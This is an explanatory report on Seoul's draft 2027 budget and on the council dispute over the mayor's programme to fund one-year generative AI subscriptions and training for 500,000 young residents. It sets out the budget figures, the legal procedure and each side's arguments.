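# Seoul's 2027 budget proposal and its plan to pay for young people's AI subscriptions

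## What Seoul proposed and who decides

Seoul, the capital of South Korea, has about 9.3 million residents. Its city government drafts a budget every autumn, and the Seoul Metropolitan Council, an elected body of 118 members, amends and adopts it before the year begins. Mayor Oh Se-hoon presented the 2027 draft on 29 October 2026. It totals 55.7445 trillion won (about $41.8 billion), 4.2667 trillion won (8.3%) more than the main budget for 2026. A main budget covers a whole calendar year, but the city can change it during the year with a supplementary budget, which the council must also approve.

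The most disputed item, and one of the smaller ones, is the 26.6 billion won Oh wants for the Youth AI Growth Right. The programme would give 500,000 residents aged 19 to 29 training and one-year subscriptions to generative AI services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In September the council removed the money for an earlier version. Oh's People Power Party has 38 of the council's seats and the Democratic Party, the party of President Lee Jae Myung, has the other 80, so the programme needs votes from the Democratic Party, which rejected the earlier version. The council plans to vote on the whole budget on 16 December 2026, and all figures for 2027 are proposals until then.

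### The totals

The figure of 55.7445 trillion won is a gross total, which counts money moved between the city's accounts twice. A Korean city keeps a general account for most of its work and special accounts for particular purposes. If the city moves 100 won from the general account to a special account, which then pays a builder 100 won, the gross total rises by 200 won although the builder receives only 100. *서울시, 내년 예산 55.7조 편성⋯"채무 안 늘리고 투자 확대"* (김, 2026), a report for the news site iNews24, also gives a net total of 50.1906 trillion won, up 8.9% on the year before. The difference of about 5.55 trillion won is the double counting. Most headlines and the percentages below use the gross figure. As shares of the net figure, the percentages would be about a ninth larger.

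The mayor does not control a good part of the money. The city passes some of it to the education office and to Seoul's districts, and spends some on its own administration. That leaves 31.5752 trillion won for policy projects, 9% more than in 2026, but national law fixes much of this too, above all the benefits for poor households. According to 박 and 윤 (2026), in *서울시 내년 예산 55조7445억원…'청년 AI·시민 주거 안정' 중점*, an article in the Korean business daily Herald Business, the city must contribute 1.17 trillion won more than last year in matching funds for state-subsidised schemes, as the national government expands programmes such as its support for marriage and child-rearing. This is more than a quarter of the increase in the total budget.

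Oh's main boast about the city's finances is that debt will not grow. The city expects to owe 11.5695 trillion won at the end of 2026 and plans to owe 11.5690 trillion at the end of 2027, a fall of only half a billion won. If the plan holds, the extra 4.27 trillion won of spending has to come from taxes, state grants and reserves. But the 2027 debt figure is a target for fourteen months after the announcement, and a supplementary budget could change it.

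The city groups its spending plans under five slogans, which translate roughly as a city of opportunity and vitality, of stable housing, of growing together, of health and safety, and of renewed urban space. Seoul proposes 780.6 billion won for public jobs for older, disabled and low-income people, and 747.8 billion won to refund part of what residents spend on public transport. It would also spend 410.9 billion won on old water mains and sewers, 236.2 billion on stormwater tunnels and pumping stations, and 138.3 billion on five urban rail lines.

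### Whether the budget is a record

*Seoul's record 2027 budget bets big on AI and housing* (Park, 2026), published in English by the Korea Herald on the day of the announcement, calls the budget a record. That description is accurate for main budgets. Subtracting the increase from the 2027 total gives a 2026 main budget of 51.4778 trillion won, well below the 2027 draft.

Seoul's 2027 draft budget is probably not the most the city has had to spend in a single year. The city drew up its first supplementary budget of 2026 in April (이, 2026, *서울시, 2조8061억원 규모 2차 추경…민생 회복·미래 성장 집중*), and by August the approved total for the year stood at 53.7674 trillion won. It then asked for another 2.8061 trillion won, which would bring the 2026 total to 56.5735 trillion won if approved in full (김, 2026, *서울시, 2.8조 규모 추경안 편성…'민생·미래·안전'에 8100억 투입*). The 2027 draft is about 1.5% smaller than that.

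The council did not approve the August request in full, so the final total for 2026 will differ from 56.5735 trillion won. The 2027 draft could be a record only if the council had cut more than 829 billion won from the request, which is more than the 810 billion won requested for all policy projects. About two-thirds of the request was money the city had to set aside by law, such as payments to districts and the education office after the closing of the previous year's accounts. The best-known cuts were much smaller. The council removed the 5.6 billion won for AI subscriptions and part of a 4.4 billion won package for Seoul's night-time economy.

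The 2027 draft is 8.3% larger than the 2026 main budget, but only 3.7% larger than the 53.7674 trillion won already approved by last August. The comparison with the main budget is fairer because the 2027 draft may well grow through supplementary budgets too. Some of the August money also went into reserve and housing funds and paid for no services in 2026.

### How large a priority AI is

Park also described the city as "prioritizing" AI access for young people and housing support, which follows the city's own presentation. Oh's officials named the gap in young people's use of AI and the stability of housing as the budget's two emphases. They listed the Youth AI Growth Right first among the projects, although the list does not follow the order of the sums.

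| Item in the 2027 draft | Won | Share of gross total |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare (the city's heading is "companionship with the vulnerable") | 17.6892 trillion | 31.7% |
| Housing | 2.5094 trillion | 4.5% |
| Public transport refunds | 747.8 billion | 1.3% |
| Five urban rail lines | 138.3 billion | 0.25% |
| Youth Employment Academy | 46 billion | 0.08% |
| Seoul Learn (a tutoring and education programme) | 26.7 billion | 0.05% |
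| Youth AI Growth Right | 26.6 billion | 0.05% |
| Youth internships | 22.3 billion | 0.04% |

The AI programme would take about one won in every 2,100. Housing would get some 94 times as much. Nor does AI account for much of the growth, since 26.6 billion won is 0.6% of the 4.27 trillion won increase. Welfare accounts for nearly half of it: the heading is up 13.1%, or roughly 2 trillion won, and within it the city's spending on livelihood, medical and education benefits alone rises by 953.1 billion won. (Some housing support for poor households could reasonably sit under either heading, so it is safer not to add the welfare and housing shares together.)

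Shares of the total budget understate what a mayor cares about, because law and existing commitments settle so much of the spending. A mayor's preferences show mostly in what is left, where a new programme of 26.6 billion won, nearly five times what the city asked for in August, is a real choice. A scheme can also cost little and matter a good deal to the people who use it. "Prioritizing" is therefore a defensible description of what Oh chose to talk about and fight for, but it misleads about where the money goes, at least for AI. The word fits housing better, although the welfare heading is still seven times larger than housing.

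The draft budget also includes two other programmes to improve young people's work prospects, both of which would spend far more per person than the Youth AI Growth Right. The Youth Employment Academy, a city training scheme, would get 46 billion won to train 4,500 AI specialists, or about 10 million won each. Seoul Young Careerience, an internship programme for students, would get 22.3 billion won and grow from 1,800 places to 2,700, at about 8 million won a place. The Youth AI Growth Right would get a little over half as much as the academy and cover 500,000 people.

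Together the three programmes cost 94.9 billion won, or 0.17% of the total. At a city hall event on 27 October, Oh suggested that subscribers go on to the internships and use the AI tools there on real work for several months, 김 (2026) reported in *오세훈 "청년 AI 지원, 시의회가 거절…내년 재추진"*.

### From the mayor's draft to the council's vote

Only the mayor can draft the budget, including the council's own spending. On 2 November the council passed a resolution asking the National Assembly for a law giving local councils more independence. In 서울신문's *서울시의회, '지방의회법 제정촉구 결의안' 통과… "지금이 골든타임, 연내 제정해야"* (2026), the council's spokesperson, Park Gyu-nam, calls it a contradiction that the council reviews and adopts the budget but must wait each year for the executive to draft the council's running costs. He also complains of a staff shortage. The council may employ only one policy aide for every two members,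 which makes 59 aides for a budget of 55.7 trillion won.

The council opened its regular session on 2 November, and Oh gave a budget speech that morning. He promised to explain the grounds for disputed projects and discuss improvements, but also to argue with conviction for policies he had promised to voters (박, 2026, *오세훈 "비판·견제는 무겁게…결과에 대한 책임은 제가"*). Council members then spent the first part of November auditing the city administration.

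The subject committees, each responsible for one field of city business, examined their parts of the budget from 20 November. The special committee on budget and accounts, or budget committee, took over on 2 December and has two weeks to review the whole budget. The full council then plans to vote on 16 December, and the session closes on 23 December.

The September supplementary budget shows how the two committee stages fit together. Subject committees had already cut it when the budget committee began work on 9 September. *서울시의회 예결특위, 추경 심의 돌입...'청년 AI·야간경제' 부활할까* (조, 2026) describes the budget committee's task as considering whether those cuts were right. There was open speculation that the committee might restore the AI money, but it did not, and on 11 September the whole sum was gone. A subject committee's cut is therefore a strong sign of the outcome, but the budget committee can still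 reverse it.

### Legal powers of the mayor and the council

The Local Autonomy Act, the national law on the powers of South Korea's mayors and local councils, sets the budget deadlines. A city of Seoul's rank must submit its budget at least 50 days before the financial year starts on 1 January, and the council must decide at least 15 days before that date. Seoul submitted its budget on 30 October, ahead of the deadline, and the council plans to vote on 16 December, right at its own deadline.

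The council can reduce or remove any item by a majority vote of the members present, which means 60 votes at full attendance. The Democratic Party has 20 more seats than that, while the People Power Party would need 22 Democrats to vote with it.

The council may not, however, raise any item of spending or create a new one without the mayor's consent. This rule matters in 2026 because the Democratic Party wants more money for housing. On 23 November the party's Seoul committee on housing supply, which is a party body and not a council committee, criticised a fall in funding for youth housing and wanted the council's review to restore it to this year's level, according to 이데일리's *與 서울 주택공급특위 "서울시, 내년 공급 예산 올해 수준 회복하라"* (2026). The majority could delete the AI subscriptions by itself, but it would need Oh's agreement to move the 26.6 billion won into housing.

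That consent is probably Oh's strongest bargaining tool, because he could offer more housing money in exchange for Democratic votes for the AI programme. Whether the Democratic Party would want such a trade depends on how strongly it objects to the programme. In September it said it sympathised with the aim and wanted a fuller plan, which the council could then examine in the main budget. 김 (2026), in *55.7조 예산안 띄운 오세훈…'청년 AI 성장권' 시의회 문턱 넘을까*, quotes an unnamed city official who thinks the council would now find it awkward to oppose everything, given Oh's more open stance, but this is the hope of someone on Oh's side.

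A mayor who loses a vote can ask the council to reconsider. Oh would have 20 days from receiving the decision and would need to give reasons. The Act allows the request when a decision exceeds the council's powers, breaks the law or clearly harms the public interest. It also allows the request when the city cannot carry out the decision within its budget, or when the council has cut spending that is required by law or needed for emergency repairs after a disaster. No law requires Seoul to buy AI subscriptions, so the natural ground for the Youth AI Growth Right would be harm to the public interest, which would be hard to show for a programme that has never existed.

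The council can then confirm its decision by a two-thirds majority of the members present, provided that more than half of all members attend. If all 118 attend, that takes 79 votes, and the Democratic Party has 80. It could still win if one of its members voted with the other side, or if four were absent, because the threshold falls with attendance (76 votes out of 114 is exactly two-thirds). The People Power Party has 38 seats, two short of the 40 needed to block. Oh could go to the Supreme Court if he believed that a confirmed decision broke the law, but a refusal to fund an optional scheme would give him few grounds for a challenge.

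Even a successful block would only undo the council's decision. It would not put the mayor's figure in its place, and a budget containing the 26.6 billion won would still need an ordinary majority. Oh seems to understand this. On 27 October, he pointed out that his party has less than a third of the seats and said that he has no way forward if the council refuses, then refuses again when asked to reconsider.

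Delay would not help the mayor either. If the council has not adopted a budget by 1 January, he may spend in line with the previous year's budget until it does. The Act limits this spending to running offices and facilities that exist under law or ordinance, meeting legal obligations, and continuing projects the council has already approved. Benefit payments and work on the railway lines would continue, but the Youth AI Growth Right could not be funded this way because the council removed it before it began. New housing schemes would also have to wait, which gives the majority some reason of its own to pass a budget on time.

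### The position in early December

The most recent stage is the budget committee's review. 박 (2026), in *시의회 예결위 본심사…서울 '한강버스‧기후동행카드' 예산 따질 것*, an interview for the newspaper Etoday on the eve of the committee's first day, gives the priorities of its chair, Park Yu-jin. The chair intends to go through every project the city has requested, and to look again at those that drew criticism in the autumn audits, such as the Hangang Bus, the city's river ferry service. He also wants firm cuts where city schemes overlap with national funding, and named Seoul's public transport pass as a case. The draft has 747.8 billion won for transport refunds, 28 times the sum for AI subscriptions, so the committee's largest decisions in money terms may well lie there. (The interview puts the amount under review at 72.27 trillion won, because the committee also handles the separate budget of Seoul's education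 office.)

As of 6 December 2026, the draft was still with the budget committee, and no committee decision on the Youth AI Growth Right had been reported. The full council was due to vote on 16 December.

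## The mayor's case for paying for AI access

Oh first promised the programme as a candidate on 29 May 2026, five days before the local elections. He offered public AI accounts to 500,000 young people in a package mostly about rent and deposits, according to Asia Business Daily's *Oh Sehoon Pledges Youth Housing and AI Access Support* (2026). He repeated the promise when he took office on 1 July and presented a plan the next day as the first policy of his new term. He has since given his reasons across speeches, press briefings and a Facebook post, and they form one argument.

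### The argument step by step

Oh's first argument is about work. At the July launch, he said that how well people use AI decides how competitive they are, and that he wanted Seoul's young people to grow into "AI natives" (정, 2026, *서울시, '청년 AI 기본권' 추진…모든 청년에 생성형 AI 무료 지원*). The claim is easiest to accept for people looking for a first job. An applicant who can use AI to analyse a firm's sales data or build a working prototype of an app can show an employer work that an equally able applicant may not have.

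ChatGPT and Gemini both have free versions, so Oh's case depends on paid access making a meaningful difference. His case is stronger for coding and AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, than for short questions. The city's August budget request specified subscriptions that would cover both coding and agents. These uses need far more computing than a short question and answer, so a free account reaches its limits sooner. If people learn to use AI mainly by practising, those who keep reaching a limit will learn less.

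Oh also makes an argument about family income. On 10 July he said that young people should compete from the same starting line whatever their parents' background, 서울신문 reported. In October he said that family circumstances should not lead to unfair results. On the day of the launch, he had warned on Facebook that a gap in AI skills among job seekers would become a lifelong gap. His reasoning seems to be that a first job affects the second, so a small early advantage can grow.

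This part of the argument does not depend on AI creating jobs. If employers have a fixed number of posts and AI skills only change who gets them, applicants whose parents pay for a subscription gain an advantage over the others. Paying for the others' subscriptions removes that advantage, which makes hiring fairer even if total employment stays the same. But a free subscription for someone who would have bought one anyway does not make hiring fairer. By Oh's reasoning, then, the plan's effect on fairness depends heavily on who receives the 500,000 places.

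Seoul also has some bargaining power with OpenAI and Google that a single customer lacks, because it would bring half a million users at once. Oh says the companies valued Seoul as a symbol too, and had agreed to $2.50 a person before the council's September cut. This would explain why the city wants to hand out subscriptions instead of cash, since young people with cash would each pay the ordinary price.

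Oh's last argument is that delay harms young people. When the council removed the money on 11 September, he said the cut had taken away young people's time of opportunity and had not merely delayed the start of a project. On 27 October he called six months a period of enormous change in AI and blamed the council for letting it pass. The argument has some force for people who are about to look for work. Someone who leaves university in February 2027 and applies for jobs that spring gets little from a subscription that arrives in the summer.

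However, Oh's figure of six months looks too high. At the launch, the city aimed to hand out subscriptions in early 2027, as Etoday reported on 2 July. The August request then moved the start forward to October 2026. A January 2027 start would be three months later than the August plan and roughly on time under the July one. The delay would reach six months only if the start slipped to the spring, which could happen if the city's talks with the companies drag on.

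Rapid change in the technology is also a weaker reason to hurry than it seems, because knowledge of a particular product goes out of date sooner when the tools change faster. General habits, such as checking an AI's answers or splitting a problem into parts, should last longer, and people can learn many of them from training as well as from early access to the best model.

Oh's second argument is about the city's economy. On 10 August he met five young founders of AI companies at a start-up centre. Asia Business Daily's *Oh Se-hoon Meets Young AI Startup CEOs* quotes him calling the scheme "the first step in growing Seoul's AI technology ecosystem". He hoped that young people who use AI would later found companies that make it, and that some of these would compete worldwide. When the city launched the plan in July, it had also tied it to its ambition of making Seoul one of the world's top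 three cities, as 이 (2026) described in *오세훈 첫 청년정책 'AI 사다리'…"핵심 인재 육성, 글로벌 톱3 도약 성장판*.

The fairness argument supports prioritising people who would otherwise go without AI, while the growth argument supports prioritising those most likely to start a company, many of whom probably pay for AI already. Oh has not said which argument should prevail if they conflict. The plan's October 2026 version mostly follows the fairness argument in choosing recipients and the growth argument in its more advanced activities.

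### "Basic right" and "caste system"

Oh often calls access to AI a "basic right" of young people. Lawyers use the Korean word, *gibonkwon*, for the fundamental rights in the constitution, such as free speech. Oh uses it more loosely, to mean a political commitment that a lack of money should not keep any young person in Seoul from using good AI tools. iNews24 reported that on 20 July he told graduates of a city training scheme he would guarantee this right so that differences in wealth did not become differences in how people could plan their future.

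The phrase does not appear to refer to a legal entitlement. Oh and his officials have not cited any law or ordinance that would let a resident demand a subscription, whereas the city must pay livelihood benefits to everyone who qualifies under national law. The Youth AI Growth Right, which the city calls a pilot, would cover at most 500,000 people for one year each. It would also exclude everyone over 29, although the city counts people up to 39 as young in its own surveys for the programme.

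By August the official name had changed from "basic right", a constitutional term, to "growth right", which has no established legal meaning. The budget request used the new name, but Oh still spoke of a basic right on the day the city submitted it.

Kim Yong-beom, the chief policy secretary to President Lee, also called access to AI a basic right on 21 July, so the language of rights is not confined to one party. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) reports his view that the state should open the AI market and then step back, helping the market with obstacles it cannot overcome alone. A Democratic council member could accept this view and still think Oh's programme is a poor way to act on it.

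The phrase "AI caste system" comes from Oh's Facebook post of 2 July, reported in *오세훈 "대학생 10명 중 6명이 AI 구독 포기…'AI 신분제' 방치 않겠다* (백, 2026). The Korean term, *sinbunje*, refers to a system of hereditary ranks like the one that divided Korean society into nobles, commoners and slaves until the late nineteenth century. Oh means that access to AI could sort people into lasting ranks determined by family money.

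Taken literally, the comparison is too strong, because a caste is fixed at birth and anyone can start paying for ChatGPT once they have a salary. It holds even loosely only if the early gap persists after people can afford the tools, and Oh has offered the least support for this part of his argument. The survey figures that he and the city cite cover the cost of subscriptions and the demand for free ones, not whether people who went without AI at 22 are still behind at 35.

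### Who would get a subscription and what comes with it

The one-year subscriptions are for residents aged 19 to 29, and the city promises them "high-performance" AI. Oh names ChatGPT and Gemini, but the city had not agreed on a price with either provider as of the budget announcement on 29 October.

Disadvantaged applicants would have first call on the places. The city's list includes:

- people on basic livelihood benefits and those just above the line for them;
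- members of single-parent families;
- disabled people;
- people who qualify for veterans' support, and soldiers discharged with injuries;
- young people who have left institutional care, and teenagers living away from their families;
- those who look after a relative;
- those who live in isolation.

Other residents in the age group would share the remaining places. Agencies that already work with the priority groups would help them apply and activate their accounts. The city also plans separate lessons for these groups on everyday uses such as organising a relative's care or writing job applications. This help matters for the fairness argument because someone who rarely leaves home may well not respond to a general call for applicants.

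Participants would have to complete an online ethics course before first using the service, and further training every quarter. The city would also guide each of them to complete at least one task a year, chosen to suit their interests and level. Examples range from organising study notes or improving the personal statement that Korean employers ask for to automating office work or building a product prototype. An AI tool would comment on the result and recommend online lessons, and the participant would then revise the work. Herald Business, which gave the fullest account of the plan on 27 October, mentions no penalty for skipping the task.

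Everyone would have access to online training courses and exercises. In the classroom, beginners would learn to write questions for an AI and check its answers, while a more advanced course would cover data analysis and automation. People who want more could apply their skills in mentoring schemes, joint projects with companies, hackathons (short contests in which teams build software) and a competition for AI agents. The city is also considering links with university courses and student clubs.

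### How the plan changed between July and October

| | Launch, 2 July | Budget request, 10 August | Plan of 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | "All young people" in Seoul | 500,000 residents aged 19 to 29, such as students and job seekers | The same number and ages, with disadvantaged applicants first |
| Services | ChatGPT and Gemini the likely choices | Generative AI, including coding and agent tools | High-performance generative AI, with talks on ChatGPT and Gemini continuing |
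| Planned start | Early 2027 | October 2026 | January 2027, if the council agrees |
| Beyond the subscription | AI study spaces and tailored training | Links to jobs and start-ups, still in preparation | Training by level, tasks with AI feedback, outside projects, coordinators, digital badges, internships |

The 500,000 figure comes from Oh's campaign pledge in May, which predates all of these versions. At the time, he listed job seekers, students, freelancers, isolated young people and care leavers as examples of who could apply, without giving any group priority. He also promised good access to AI in public libraries, youth centres and universities. Herald Business's account of the October plan mentions neither that promise nor the study spaces from July. The programme has become more generous to its participants but perhaps less generous to everyone else, who could also have used the shared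 facilities.

In August the city described the scheme as a year of access, but the 5.6 billion won it requested covered only the first three months. The rest of the money would presumably have come from the 2027 budget. Council members who approved the request would have been starting a program whose remaining months would cost much more.

The city was still working on the design when it asked for the money. Three days before the request, 이데일리 reported that officials had begun drawing up a path from AI training to work experience, jobs and start-ups. Eight days after the request, a city planning committee met to review the plan's progress and discuss its direction, according to *서울시 'G3 서울 기획위 청년 정책간담회' 개최...AI 지원·상권 활성화 집중* (조, 2026). The results of the first survey of demand appeared on 7 September, four weeks after the request and two days before the budget committee began its review,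 according to *서울 청년 86.7% “AI 사다리 참여 희망”…AI 이용권 가장 필요* (정, 2026).

These dates also help show how much of the October plan was a response to the council. Park Ju-hee, the official in charge of youth policy, said on 27 October that the city would do more than hand out subscriptions. The city already intended this in July, when the launch included tailored training. After the cut, it mostly added detail about what the training would contain, who would get priority and what participants would do with the tools.

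In September, the Democratic Party complained that the city had not worked out whom to support or how to deliver the service. The priority groups and the help from specialist agencies partly answer the first complaint, and the courses and tasks answer much of the second. The city has also now finished two surveys. But a list of priority groups does not explain why 500,000 is the right number of places. Better courses also cannot resolve the party's objection that the city had not completed its prior consultation, the review that a local government must seek from the national welfare ministry before it starts a social security scheme.

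### The event on 27 October

The city presented the revised plan at City Hall to just over a hundred people. 이데일리 describes them as students, job seekers, AI experts and people from companies and universities. Oh told them that sharing how badly they needed the policy could help him persuade the council. The audience was not a neutral sample of young people in Seoul, so their comments are better evidence of how some of them use AI than of how many young people want the programme.

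Some young people said AI had let them enter competitions outside their field of study. Others had used it to plan a business, from market research to service design and content production. Participants also said that paid subscriptions were a considerable burden. The examples support Oh's claim that AI can widen what a young person attempts, but they come from people who were already using it without the city's help.

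Speakers at the open discussion, including experts, argued that young people need not only AI subscriptions but also experience of solving real problems for companies, because skill with AI now counts in the competition for jobs. They also discussed how AI is changing recruitment, and the need for more practical teaching and more programmes run with employers.

The October plan would partly meet these requests. The city wants companies, small businesses and public bodies to supply problems from their own work for participants to solve. Participants would earn digital badges certifying the courses and tasks they complete, and the city would help them build a portfolio to show employers, 김 reported. Dedicated coordinators and visiting teachers would support disadvantaged participants.

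The difficulty is scale, because the draft budget pays for only 2,700 of the internships that Oh wants to link to the programme, about one for every 185 subscribers. Projects with companies may reach more people, but each small business has to explain its problem, provide data and review the results, and the city has not said how many firms have agreed to this. For most participants, the practical part would probably be a task from a list, with comments from an AI. This could still be useful, but it is quite different from what the speakers asked for.

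One participant regretted that the plan announced in July had not gone ahead and asked Oh whether it would really happen in 2027. Oh replied that he was not confident about an early start, because the companies no longer accepted the earlier price. In his speech that day, however, he said that preparations were complete and that the programme could start in January if the budget passed. Both statements can be true, since the city's staff may be ready before the city has a contract. Even if the council approves the budget on 16 December, subscriptions may therefore not start in January.

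### Details the city has not published

As of early December, the city had said who would get priority but not how it would choose among the other applicants. It could take them in order of application, draw lots or rank them by income. First come, first served would favour people who follow city announcements and already know they want the product. The city had also not said whether people who already pay for their own subscription could apply. If they could, some of the money would only replace private spending.

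The limits on use are equally unclear. A subscription can include the strongest model or a cheaper one, and it can allow hours of work with an agent each day or only a few requests. The city has published such limits for Seoul Learn AI, which it opened in June to give up to 1,000 members of its Seoul Learn programme access to nine paid services. *Seoul Learn offers students free access to ChatGPT, other premium AI tools* (Lee, 2026) gives the allowance as 10,000 credits a month, worth about 21,000 won. That scheme runs for up to nine months and includes training in AI ethics and a skills assessment every three months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Use ChatGPT for Free with Seoul Learn*. It is fair that the city has not yet given a figure for the larger programme, because the limits depend on contracts it has not signed. But without knowing the limits, the council cannot tell whether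 the subscriptions would be good enough for the coding and agent work that Oh's argument depends on.

Data protection deserves more attention than it has had. Participants would use the accounts for personal statements, job applications and caring for relatives, and many of those given priority would have disclosed a disability, poverty or time in care to qualify. The city has not said whether it or the companies could see what people type, whether the companies could train their models on it, or what would happen to an account after the free year.

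The city also has not said how it would judge success. On 2 November, 김 listed the criteria for results, the conditions of use and the running of the courses among the points the council was likely to examine. Badges and completed tasks would show that people took part, but Oh's argument is about jobs and lasting inequality. A proper test would therefore follow participants into work and compare them with similar people who had no subscription. If more people apply than there are places, a lottery for the remaining places would provide that comparison at little extra cost, but the city would have to decide on it before the first accounts open.

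## The council majority's case against funding it as planned

On 10 August 2026, the city requested 5.625 billion won for the Youth AI Growth Right, about 0.2% of its proposed 2.8 trillion won second supplementary budget of the year. A subject committee had already cut the item when the budget committee took up the request on 9 September. Members from both parties argued over it until late on 10 September, according to Herald Business. The next day the budget committee passed an amended budget without the money, and the full council confirmed this that afternoon, as 조 reported.

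The AI programme was the largest of the items that Herald Business lists as removed in full. The others were 288 million won for the piers of the Hangang Bus, 100 million for planning a pedestrian bridge over the river, 77 million and 55 million for two schemes to support business districts, and 24 million for healthy meals for young people. These five total 544 million won, less than a tenth of the AI programme's funding.

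Removing the programme did little to reduce the city's spending. The amended budget brought the 2026 total to 56.5727 trillion won, only 0.8 billion less than if the council had approved the whole request. Most of the money must therefore have gone to other items or into reserves. Because increases need the mayor's consent, Oh's administration presumably agreed to at least some of these changes. (The final figure also confirms that the 2027 draft is smaller than the 2026 budget after its supplements.)

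### The majority's reasons

Park Yu-jin, the Democratic Party member who chairs the budget committee, said that all its members agreed with widening young people's chances to use AI. But he said that because money was limited, the city should first work out who should get what support, and how, to do the most good. 김 describes the party's position as a request for a more concrete plan, which the council would review with the main budget.

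The party said that the city had not completed its prior consultation with the national welfare ministry, had not adequately justified the number of recipients, had surveyed demand too late, and had left the details of eligibility and delivery unclear.

The complaint about the number is hard to answer because Oh made his campaign pledge before the city had surveyed anyone or agreed a price. A city could justify 500,000 places by estimating how many residents aged 19 to 29 want a paid service and cannot afford one, or by dividing the sum it was willing to spend by the price, but any such calculation came after the pledge. The number also does not fit easily with the July offer to every young person in Seoul, which 정 reported. Seoul has more than a million residents in the age group, so 500,000 places would leave out a large share of them.

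The number largely determines the cost. If only 150,000 people both need a subscription and would use it, most of the money would be wasted. If 800,000 do, the city needs a fair way to turn down 300,000 of them. A council member could not tell from the August request which problem was more likely.

The complaint about the survey is weaker. The city published the results of its August survey four days before the vote. 정 gives the sample as 6,466 people, of whom 6,114 were aged 19 to 39. Council members therefore had some evidence of demand, but little time to study it, and the published age range was much wider than the programme's. The results also could not have shaped the request, which came first. An earlier survey would have helped the city choose the number of places, but it would probably still have found the programme popular, since most respondents said they wanted to take part.

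The August request left unclear whether someone with a well-paid job could apply, and whether students from poor families would get priority over those from rich ones. This was a serious gap because Oh justified the scheme by differences in family income. The city was also still discussing the programme's direction after requesting the money, which lends some support to Park's charge that it was in a hurry.

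The council could have approved a smaller sum for a trial with, say, 20,000 disadvantaged young people, to measure how many activated their accounts and what they used them for. This might have addressed the majority's concern about effectiveness better than waiting, since some questions about delivery are hard to answer without trying the programme. However, the council cannot redesign the programme by itself, and a smaller trial would have needed the city's consent and a new agreement with the AI companies.

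### Prior consultation with the welfare ministry

South Korea's Framework Act on Social Security requires consultation on new schemes and on changes to existing ones. The review covers whether the scheme is justified, how it relates to existing ones, and how it would affect the delivery of welfare services. One purpose is to stop several public bodies from paying for the same thing while other needs go unmet. If the two sides cannot agree, the national Social Security Committee mediates.

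A straightforward review normally takes about two months, but it can take much longer if the ministry asks for changes. The original start date in early 2027 left ample time. After the city moved the start forward to October 2026, a two-month review would have had to begin by the end of July to leave time for the city to sign contracts and open accounts. The earlier start date may be partly why the consultation is unfinished.

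Whether the Act covers AI subscriptions depends on its definition of social security, which includes social insurance such as pensions, public assistance for the poor, and "social services". The Act defines social services broadly, as support for people who need help in fields such as welfare, education, employment and housing. This support can include providing information or helping people develop their abilities. Training and software for young job seekers fit this description fairly well.

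The Act probably does apply. Oh has mostly defended the programme on grounds of fairness, and the October plan gives disadvantaged applicants priority, which makes it look more like a social service. The city could reply that a programme open to rich and poor alike is closer to general education or industrial policy, and Oh's argument that AI users will go on to found companies would support that view. But the Democratic Party complained that the consultation was incomplete, which suggests that the two sides disagreed more about timing than about the definition of a social service.

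Seoul has gone ahead with a youth payment without the ministry's agreement before. In 2015 the city, under a mayor from the Democratic camp, announced an allowance of 500,000 won a month for young people looking for work. It argued at first that the allowance was not social security and needed no consultation. The two sides later held talks, but the ministry did not accept the scheme. In August 2016 the city paid the first month's allowance to about 2,800 people anyway. The ministry ordered it to stop and cancelled the decision the next day, using the national government's power to overturn unlawful acts by local authorities. Seoul went to the Supreme Court, but the payments stopped. The ministry accepted a revised scheme in April 2017, and the two sides dropped their lawsuits later that year.

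A similar order against the Youth AI Growth Right could cause the city more trouble. The city could stop a monthly allowance after one payment, but it would buy the subscriptions under contracts with foreign companies and might owe them money for accounts it had to close. The council therefore had a practical reason to want the ministry's answer before the city signed the contracts.

The unfinished consultation does not by itself justify removing all the money, because the law requires the consultation before the scheme starts, and the council could have asked the city to hold the funds until the ministry replied. But Park's committee would then have had to trust the city to wait, and would have approved the programme in principle while its other complaints were unresolved. The consultation was therefore probably one of several reasons, and not the decisive one.

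It is unclear whether the city has since completed the process. In a report of 27 October on the revised plan, 김 lists the unfinished consultation among the party's complaints but mentions no decision by the ministry. The September vote and the vote planned for 16 December are more than three months apart, which is long enough for an ordinary review even if the city applied only after the cut. If the consultation is still open on 16 December, the city will find it harder to blame a lack of time than it did in September.

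### The replies from Oh and his party

Oh responded to the vote on social media within hours. He accused the council of taking away young people's time of opportunity, and said the majority had failed to identify any serious problem and had labeled the policy shoddy without grounds. He called cutting the whole sum an obvious abuse of power by the majority. 서울신문 also reported that he accused political interests of hacking the citizens' budget to pieces.

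Oh is wrong to claim that the majority found no serious problem, because the city has not finished a legally required review for a scheme due to start within weeks and has not stated a basis for its target of 500,000 people. His objection that the council removed all the funding is stronger, because neither problem shows that a smaller or later programme would fail.

The evidence for a political motive is mixed. The Democrats cut money for the first policy of Oh's new term and for the Hangang Bus, another project closely tied to him. But they left much of his night-time economy programme alone. Herald Business lists six of its projects, worth about 2.1 billion won in total, that passed unchanged, including 1.2 billion won for outdoor night markets and 290 million for a night festival on Namsan, a hill in central Seoul. A majority that wanted only to deny the mayor a success could have cut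 these too. Parties often have mixed motives, and a complaint about an unfinished plan can be correct even if the people making it are glad to see the mayor lose.

On the day of the vote, Choi Won-seon, the People Power Party's spokesperson in the council, criticized the Democratic Party for cutting the money for young people's AI use and then holding a forum on how to support it. According to Herald Business, she argued that a forum is useful but that policy also needs a budget and a system of support. She asked the council to reconsider the funding.

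The two actions are less inconsistent than Choi suggests. A party that supports an aim but thinks the plan isn't ready has good reason to hold a forum about the plan. (Her statement came out on the day of the full council's vote, so the forum probably followed one of the earlier committee decisions.) Her complaint would be stronger if the Democrats kept praising the aim while rejecting each new version of the plan without proposing their own.

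In the same statement, Choi criticised the majority for passing an ordinance on public jobs for disabled people, warning that a majority of seats does not make a policy sound. She said that rallies, protests and similar activities had made up 50.4% of participants' activity in an earlier jobs scheme, and that the city should analyse the scheme's results and fix its design before bringing it back. The Democrats had made a similar argument about the AI programme, saying the city should prepare properly before spending. Unlike the AI programme, the jobs scheme had a record to examine. Even so, each party asked for more preparation when it disliked the proposal and for faster action when it liked it, so their appeals to careful deliberation are little evidence of either proposal's merits.

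### Whether national programmes would do the same job

By December the budget committee had another test to apply, which was whether a city scheme overlaps with national funding. Park told Etoday that he wanted cuts where there was such overlap, and that spending should put vulnerable groups first. His example was the Climate Card, a transport pass that is changing to fit a national pass called Everyone's Card. He was describing general priorities for a very large budget, and we can't tell from his example how he would judge the AI programme.

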